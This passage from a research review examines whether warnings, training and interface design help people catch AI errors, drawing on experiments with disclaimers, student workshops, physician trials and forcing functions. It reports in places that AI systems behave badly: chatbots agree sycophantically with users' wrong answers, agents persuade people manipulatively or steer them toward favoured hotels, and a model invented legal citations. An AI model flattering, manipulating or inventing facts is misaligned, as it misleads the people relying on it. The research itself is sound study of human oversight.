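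### An instruction that changed very little

Asking people to be skeptical does not always make them more suspicious. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* summarizes four experiments that the university's psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau (2025) ran with 131 people in total. In two, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether images were real or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online.

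Participants first classified 216 items alone, then did the task again in a second session with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and then 90% again. The advice was only a label, such as "real" or "fake", with no reasons, so the study can't show how an instruction to be skeptical would affect someone reading a fluent explanation.

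The researchers told all participants that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors. They also told one group that people can often spot such errors and that intuition helps them do so. They asked this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau used d′ to measure how well people sorted the items, rather than how well they told right advice from wrong. Right advice raised d′ by 1.4 in the skeptical group and 1.5 in the neutral group, compared with working alone. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68, respectively. The instruction to be skeptical probably reduced the gain from right advice, but the difference in harm from wrong advice could be chance. Over the whole session, advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the skeptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group.

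Researchers at Paderborn University conclude that encouraging skepticism tends to worsen performance. That conclusion is a little strong, because the estimates for people who were and weren't told to be skeptical overlap. Those told to be skeptical did better in only one of the four experiments, which used shapes in the laboratory. The other three showed either no difference or a slight disadvantage. The two groups also accepted the advice about equally often, and the acceptance data were roughly 14 times as likely if the instruction had no effect as if it had one.

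Participants reported less trust and more distrust when the accuracy of the advice fell to 60% and then 45%, but not after the first drop to 75%. When the advice improved again, their trust did not recover, but their performance returned to its earlier level. They were apparently using the advice much as before while saying they trusted it less. Measuring only reported trust could therefore give a misleading picture of what a warning does.

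### Warnings that reduced mistakes

Other experiments have found that even a warning of a sentence or two can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures as positive or negative and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same narrow majority of one colour.

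In the second experiment, all 198 participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. About half also read a warning, shown once before the first picture, that AI systems can be biased or wrong. People without the warning followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, compared with 17% for people who saw it. On equally difficult pictures where the advice was right, both groups made mistakes 6% of the time, so the warning did not appear to make people less accurate when the advice was good.

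The warning's effect lasted after the AI's advice ended. In a final round without advice, unwarned participants still made the AI's characteristic mistake on about 28% of the relevant pictures, compared with 14% for warned participants. But the warning protected people only partly. In a third experiment, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

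Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning attached to AI answers that came with explanations. Their 400 online participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw GPT-4o's answer and reasoning, and then answered again. The researchers controlled the quality of the advice, which was right half the time on the LSAT questions. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might not know the full context.

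The table compares the warnings' effects in these two studies. The rates for Bo and colleagues cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, right advice means advice that would have improved the estimate, and following it means moving more than halfway towards it. The d′ and c columns are again calculated from the published averages.

| Task and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
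|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, no warning | 94% | 30% | 2.08 | −0.52 |
| Tissue, warning | 94% | 17% | 2.51 | −0.30 |
| LSAT, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. They followed wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often. They were also the only group whose confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following right advice. On the jars, people followed both right and wrong advice a little less often, so d′ stayed the same and only c changed.

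The LSAT result is fragile, however. Bo and colleagues measured success by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, with a p-value of 0.04. But they tested three ways of changing the advice, each on the LSAT questions and on three definitions of reliance for the jars, and only this one of the twelve comparisons was significant. Even if none of the changes had any effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time. The result also rests on only two questions, and people who saw the disclaimer did not give significantly more correct answers.

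The ratio is also a poor measure of skill. For the hypothetical warned reviewer, it would rise from 1.33 to 1.58 even though d′ would fall slightly. This does not affect the LSAT result, because the warning there did not make people follow right advice less often, but it could make other warnings look more effective than they are.

Bo and colleagues tried two other changes to the advice. One highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The other left out the model's final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. On the LSAT questions, both changes significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, but that difference was not significant. A plain sentence at the end of the advice worked at least as well as either change.

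Longer texts have had some success too. Puppart and Aru report that a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students in a study by Morrill and Noetel (2023). A fall in both is more encouraging than a fall in over-reliance alone, because it suggests the students got better at telling when to rely on AI. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and that people may respond differently to ChatGPT.

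### Timing, repetition and wording

Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning may work better if it stays on the screen than if it appears only at the start. But Vicente and Matute showed their warning once and found no sign that its effect faded over the next 60 pictures. Bo and colleagues attached a disclaimer to every answer, and it improved discrimination on one task but not clearly on the other. They also point out that people learn to ignore alarms that are always on, but their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, too few to test this.

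Exact figures don't seem to matter much. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed the wrong advice 13% of the time. The rate was 20% among students who read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who read nothing about accuracy. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, and the general warning in the second experiment worked about as well as the 20% error figure.

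Students who read nothing about accuracy made the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when it was actually 17%), but they still followed its wrong advice most often. Knowing how often an AI fails can help people decide how suspicious to be overall, but not which answers to suspect.

A warning might do more if it described where the AI is likely to fail. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) tested a short warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru report that the warning significantly reduced over-reliance, but general suspicion could also have produced this reduction.

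*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of selective caution is possible, since someone who understands an AI system can trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. Peters and Scharlau started from a similar idea, but their participants mostly treated trust and distrust as opposites, reporting less of one when they reported more of the other. That may be because the researchers measured each with a single question.

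There is better evidence that people can be selective about what they ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues studied about 600 Australian adults without a university education, some of whom saw either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask it higher-risk questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. People can usually see that a question is risky before they ask it, but a wrong answer may look just like a right one. The trial measured what people intended to ask, so it can't show whether they would judge the answers better.

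Reading about how AI works can also make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI delegated decisions to it 14.1 percentage points more often. The AI improved performance on average, so delegating more may have been sensible.

### Why some warnings work

The results may conflict because the comparison groups knew different things. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the unwarned group had read only that AI can reduce human error. Peters and Scharlau's neutral group already knew that the AI made mistakes, and the skeptical group received a stronger version of the same message. Vicente and Matute therefore measured the effect of a first warning, while Peters and Scharlau measured the added effect of a stronger one. Most people who use chatbots have already seen a disclaimer, so another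 one may have as little effect on them as the stronger warning had on Peters and Scharlau's participants.

The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Anyone can compare the amounts of dark and light in a picture, and Vicente and Matute's participants had to pass a practice test before they began. Many of their mistakes probably came from not looking closely enough, which a warning can correct. An LSAT question is much harder, but it contains everything a reader needs to check the answer. In a photograph of a jar of beans, many of the beans are hidden behind others, so a person who distrusts the AI's estimate has little to check it against except another guess.

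On this view, a warning can prompt people to use the skill they already have, but it doesn't teach them a new one. It should raise d′ when they could catch the error by looking, and otherwise change only c or nothing. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification and mean that warnings can do little about unfaithful explanations that contain no visible clue.

The explanation doesn't fit every result. The Estonian students could have noticed that a weight of −200 grams is impossible, and the longer text had advised them to look for flawed reasoning. Perhaps they had stopped reading the solutions closely by then, or did not know what to do with an error they found. Bo and colleagues offer another explanation for their own results. The advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have adopted or dismissed it without working through it. An experiment that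 gave the same warning for easy and hard versions of one task could separate these possibilities.

### The same problem with false news

*Striking the balance between fake and real* (2023) notes that warnings about misinformation may make people doubt accurate stories as well as false ones. Its experiment, with 1,105 people in the United States, compared traditional warnings with versions that put the threat in context, which were meant to preserve trust in accurate news.

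Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) raised the same concern about games that teach players to recognize the tricks used in false news. They used signal detection methods to reanalyse earlier experiments and found that players had become more suspicious of news in general without getting better at telling true stories from false ones. Other researchers have since disputed this conclusion.

The comparison with AI warnings is loose. A headline usually gives a reader less to check than a worked solution does. People in the warning experiments also only read a message, whereas playing a game takes more effort and lets people make choices and see the results.

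## What courses and practice add

Unlike a warning, a course can give people practice and feedback on whether they were right. Recent studies have tested training ranging from short videos to 20 hours of teaching. Most of this training covered how to use AI well in general, so the results show more about whether trained people question, check and overrule AI sensibly than about how well they judge its explanations.

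### A workshop for teenagers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Each small group then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

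Two days later, the pupils and others who had not attended the workshop each solved six science problems with help from a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

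| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The evidence that the workshop taught pupils to spot poor prompts is weak. Trained pupils accepted fewer prompts of both kinds than the other group did. The gap was larger for poor prompts (15 percentage points compared with 5), but the difference between the two gaps was not significant. Discrimination (d′) averaged 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other group, but this difference was not significant either. Each pupil saw only three prompts of each kind, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

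Clerc and colleagues also found no difference in response bias, but they measured it with a statistic called β instead of c. The two are related by a simple formula:

β = e^(d′ × c)

When d′ is small, β stays close to 1 even if people lean strongly towards accepting. The acceptance rates in the table give nearly the same β for both groups, about 0.81 for the workshop group and 0.79 for the others, but c is −0.35 for the workshop group and −0.62 for the others. The trained pupils therefore seem to have leaned less towards accepting prompts, like the warned reviewer in the earlier example, and they may also have become more skilled.

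Pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence of skill. In both groups, these judgements depended on whether the prompt had been good, but the effect, measured in odds, was about 2.5 times as large in the workshop group. General suspicion would have lowered pupils' opinion of all the answers, so it does not easily explain this result. The researchers had checked that poor prompts usually led to poor answers. However, they did not keep the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they could not compare each judgement with the answer the pupil had seen. The poor answers were also mostly vague or incomplete, and noticing this is different from finding a false step in a complete solution.

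Pupils who had not attended the workshop wrote answers that scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they used one. Trained pupils' answers scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced one. The difference between the groups was significant, although the comparison could include only pupils who accepted some good prompts and replaced others. Training may therefore make unnecessary suspicion less harmful, because pupils who know how to write a good prompt lose little when they reject one.

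Follow-up questions also seemed to help only the trained pupils. After these pupils had accepted a poor prompt, their final answers scored about 5 points higher when they asked a follow-up question. The workshop may have taught pupils to ask better questions, or the trained pupils who asked follow-up questions may have been stronger at science.

The researchers couldn't assign pupils at random, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and the trained classes may have been better at science from the start. Of the 162 pupils who began the study, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. The 27 were about a quarter of those who attended the workshop, and if they were less able or less interested than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. Either the class assignment or the missing pupils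 could account for the one-point gain in final scores. The difference in follow-up questions is much larger and harder to explain this way, although nobody knows whether the habit lasted longer than two days.

### Doctors who had already taken a course

Much longer training did not stop doctors from being misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the patients. The other half received recommendations without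 these errors.

Expert graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctors' diagnoses and reasoning. Doctors who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the other three, the difference on those patients was about twice as large.

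According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, even though doing so was voluntary and the doctors had taken a course on its weaknesses.

The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. But it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it and others to wait, and give both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice.

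The 14 points also combine two kinds of loss. A doctor who receives a wrong recommendation may follow it, and also misses the right one that the other group received. The second loss could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, trained doctors averaged 71.4% when they could use a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. The two trials may have used different cases, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But even the doctors with flawed recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored far above 42.6%, so they may still have been better off than with no AI.

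In the earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it. Some doctors may have rejected or overlooked its correct suggestions, and others may not have consulted it on every case. Trained doctors can therefore use AI too little as well as too much, and a course that only made them more cautious would worsen the underuse.

In a later trial, doctors did better when they had information about which recommendations to suspect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were flawed. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and a score averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families.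 These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups had taken AI training, so the cues must have added something the training had not. The trial tested the two cues together, but the light is the more likely cause because it pointed to particular cases. However, the doctors may simply have followed the light, in which case their judgments would be only as accurate as the three models behind it.

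### Behaviour and self-rated literacy

Many studies of AI courses measure "AI literacy" by asking people to rate their own knowledge and skills. Self-ratings are quick to collect, but a course can make people feel more competent without changing how they act. Clerc and colleagues asked pupils about their views of AI and how they monitored their own thinking. Neither set of responses predicted how well the pupils handled prompts or how good their final answers were.

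In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured both self-rated literacy and behaviour. They built LLMimic, a game in which the player takes the role of a language model in training. Players choose likely next words, then imitate examples of good answers, then pick the reply that would earn the higher reward. They get feedback after each choice. The game also shows how models can persuade people with emotional appeals and personal details.

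The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI agent that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels, favouring some over others.

People who had played the game rated their AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 compared with 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70). Their odds of paying or choosing a favoured hotel were also 42% lower. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. The reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), with a confidence interval running from almost no effect to about two-thirds lower odds. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a general loss of trust does not readily explain the difference in behaviour.

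The players were persuaded less often in all three situations, including the one with a real charity, where refusing to donate avoided no mistake, so their resistance alone doesn't show better judgment. Among people who did pay, the players gave more to the charity than the video group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 compared with $61). Fan and colleagues suggest that the players responded differently to honest and malicious requests instead of just spending less. But the averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the people who paid may have differed between the groups. Recommendations that were clearly good or bad would test judgment better.

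A more specific lesson changed what the AI said but did not improve people's decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for surviving an emergency. For each of four emergencies, two before the lesson and two after it, they made a first ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then made a final one.

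All participants watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about sycophancy and five ways to reduce it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking the AI for criticism and evidence.

The AI tended to repeat people's mistakes in its advice, and the more often it did, the worse their final rankings were. After the sycophancy lesson, the AI was much less likely to put a wrongly chosen item in the same position as the person had (74% lower odds than in the other group). But it was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its list, and the lesson did not make final rankings significantly more accurate.

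The first result may also overstate the lesson's effect. On a related measure, the AI had agreed more closely with the sycophancy group than with the other group before the lesson, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. But the comparison group had also heard about sycophancy, so the study measured only the effect of the extra teaching. With 60 people, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in the rankings.

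Koyuturk and colleagues' approach could still be useful because it does not depend on people spotting a bad explanation. If a reviewer asks for an assessment without revealing a preferred answer, the model has less opportunity to fit its reasons to that answer. But the reviewer has to know to do this before the conversation starts, and in their study people's first rankings continued to influence the advice.

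People who think they know a lot about AI may be worse at judging how well they have done with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 LSAT logic problems with AI and then estimated their scores. They overestimated by about four points on average, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, and people with higher AI literacy gave less accurate estimates. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem, and often copied in the question and accepted the solution without checking it.

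Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told the university that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The study didn't teach anyone about AI, so it can't show that literacy causes overconfidence. Confident people may rate both their literacy and their performance highly. The result is still a good reason not to use self-rated literacy as evidence that a course has worked. If a course raises people's opinion of their skill more than it raises the skill, they may check AI output less afterwards.

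### Practice with a system that fails

Operators of automated equipment face a similar problem to reviewers of AI answers, and researchers have studied how to train operators for much longer. In one approach, trainees practise with a system that sometimes fails, so they see its failures for themselves.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. They spent a four-hour session learning to find faults without the aid, then trained with it in a second session.

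The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the others. The researchers gave the second group feedback to make sure they noticed the misses. In the test that followed, the aid handled most faults correctly but failed to raise an alarm for two and misdiagnosed the last fault.

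Students who had experienced missed alarms were more likely to notice the next one. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm in the test, 18% of these students missed the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned about failures. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the students who had only been warned had apparently learned from the first.

But the practice did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had also checked about 60% of the relevant readings when the aid's earlier diagnoses were right. The practice had taught students to watch for missing alarms but had not made them more careful about the aid's diagnoses when it did raise an alarm.

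Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead. Afterwards, these trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that the aid might fail, but they did not check the system more often when there was no alarm. In both experiments, people became more careful about the kind of failure they had seen.

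This is encouraging in one way, because a general increase in suspicion would have affected both kinds of checking. But it also means training has to cover each kind of failure. A course that shows reviewers wrong calculations may teach them to check calculations but leave them just as likely to accept invented references or missing steps. Nobody has tested this directly with language models, whose mistakes are more varied than those of a fault-finding aid.

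Checking was necessary to catch the wrong diagnosis, but it was not always enough. Students who caught it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. However, about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They either misunderstood the evidence or gave it too little weight, even after hours of practice at finding faults themselves. Reviewers may similarly open the right source and still accept a false claim.

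*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the field, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Their training greatly reduced one kind of mistake, but some people still made it, and the training had no effect on another kind.

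### No tested course in judging faithfulness

No published study seems to have trained people, with feedback, to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The closest is probably *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Its participants saw a curve with a heat map marking the parts that had supposedly mattered most to an AI's decision, and predicted how the AI had classified the curve. During training, they found out the AI's decision after each prediction, which gave them a chance to learn how the heat maps related to its decisions. But they did not find out whether a particular heat map was accurate.

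Such a course would need cases where the cause of the model's answer is known, and hint tests can supply some. A trainee could read a question that includes a professor's opinion, along with the model's answer and explanation. The trainee would judge whether the opinion changed the answer, then learn whether it did. This would at least teach people to search a prompt for influences that the explanation leaves out. It would not help when the reader can't see the influence, such as a habit the model acquired in training.

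Research on deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos made with AI, suggests that a little feedback may not be enough. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), neither practising on ten images with feedback nor learning how AI generates images improved people's ability to tell real images from fake ones. The researchers suggest that ten examples may be too few. They cite an earlier study in which feedback on 128 images improved people's judgements of AI-generated faces, although accuracy was still no better than chance.

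In another study they cite, people became better at detecting fake faces after watching real faces change into fake ones step by step. The researchers argue that knowing how images are made helps only when people also see the flaws the process leaves. If the same is true of AI explanations, a lecture on how language models work would do little by itself, and trainees would need to compare faithful and unfaithful explanations side by side. Even that would not help when the text contains no sign that the explanation is unfaithful.

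### What European law expects of training

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on people to catch AI mistakes. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and other areas where mistakes can seriously affect people. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it when necessary, and remain aware of automation bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

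Article 4, on AI literacy, covers many more organizations because it is not limited to high-risk systems. It originally required companies that provide or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, weakened this requirement. Under the new wording, which 9am.works (2026) reproduces, companies must take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among the people who operate and use AI systems for them, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, which legally requires companies to make an effort but does not hold them responsible for a particular result.

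The evidence partly supports the weaker wording, since no one has shown that a course can bring every employee to a reliable standard. But under that wording, a company can comply with Article 4 without finding out whether its training works. Staff could complete a course, rate themselves as more AI-literate and still accept the same wrong answers.

So a company that needs overseers under Article 14 should not treat a completed course as evidence that someone can do the job. Knowing about automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since most of Bahner and colleagues' students followed the wrong diagnosis after being warned that the aid could fail.

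Training is still worth providing, especially if people practise on the kinds of mistakes they will meet at work. The company could test them on right and wrong outputs from the system they will oversee, and count how many of each they accept. If they still can't tell the two apart, more teaching may not help. Most of Article 14's demands concern the system's design. The trial with the coloured lights suggests that this is sensible, because even trained doctors made better decisions when the system showed them which advice to doubt.

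## Whether careful review can be fast

A reviewer who knows how to find a false step still needs time to look for it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, so nobody could check them all. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may accept a model's output unverified when a task demands more time and attention than they have. But people also skip quick checks. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, although looking up the cases would probably have exposed the problem in minutes.

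### Why people skip checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often unconsciously. Many people will accept an AI's answer without checking its explanation if that takes about as much work as solving the problem alone, but more will check if checking becomes much easier than solving.

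They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's example. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

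In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Seeing the route also made them more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting more answers, right or wrong. But when the researchers wrote out the route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. The words contained the same information as the drawing but took much more effort to follow.

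In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each maze they got right than when they earned one cent. In the fifth, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for written directions.

These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect checking, but the explanations were unusually helpful. Anyone who followed a wrong route to the end would see it cross a wall. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Language models do not mark their false steps, and a false step in a long argument can be as hard to find as the right answer. The researchers also did not list decision time among their measures, so the experiments show that easier checking reduces over-reliance, but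 not how much time it saves.

The lawyers' case fits this account only if they saw little benefit in checking. That is possible, since someone who believes a system never invents cases has no reason to check that they exist, even if the search is quick.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Psychologists call such interventions cognitive forcing functions, and hospitals use them too, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice. In one, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

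The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. The table covers the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

| Help | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
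|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with explanation and forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. But it made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forced thinking, so forced thinking also seems to have led them to reject more good advice. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forced thinking would have lowered their accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

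*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective of these designs as often frustrating or cumbersome to users, but the average ratings were milder. On a five-point scale, people rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system frequently, but those differences could have been due to chance. However, people tended to correct more of the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted less.

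Buçinca and colleagues also looked at need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase was not statistically significant. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, so it is uncertain whether forced thinking mainly helps people who already like to think.

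The researchers did not measure decision time either. The study took 15 minutes on average for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds each, so a 30-second wait was a large addition. They found no significant differences between the three designs. If the button works as well as the wait, it would be a much faster option, but the study was too small to show that it does.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured time in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants treated sick aliens by working through rules that linked symptoms to medicines. They saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering, after giving a first answer, at random, or not at all. In the second experiment, some of the 316 participants worked against a timer.

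Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster than the others and accepted more wrong advice. The researchers did not find these differences without the timer. Seeing the AI's answer first may therefore save time mainly when people are in a hurry, which is also when they are most likely to accept its mistakes. In the first experiment, with 159 people, some blocks were timed and others were not. People who had worked under pressure behaved much the same way after the timer was removed, so a rushed start may affect later decisions too.

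Some people also relied too heavily on the AI throughout. Participants who accepted wrong advice more often in the first half of the experiment tended to do so in the second half too, and they were faster on average. The other participants, when given a mix of AI help, did better than either the AI alone or people working alone. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing down only the people who rely too much on the AI, for instance by asking them to answer first.

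Forced thinking does not always work. *AI Watchdog (2026)*, a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forced-thinking interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people with a low need for cognition. The interventions may have failed because a pause helps only if people can use it to check the AI's answer. People can find the bread that the AI missed by looking at a picture of a meal, but they can't tell from a case file whether a patient will become violent.

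### Sources, passages or explanations

Reviewers of AI answers often have a document to check them against, and the software can help by showing the relevant part. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help. They gave 162 people answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found. An AI had supposedly extracted these answers from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

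The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The others follow from its accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Checking aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
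| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

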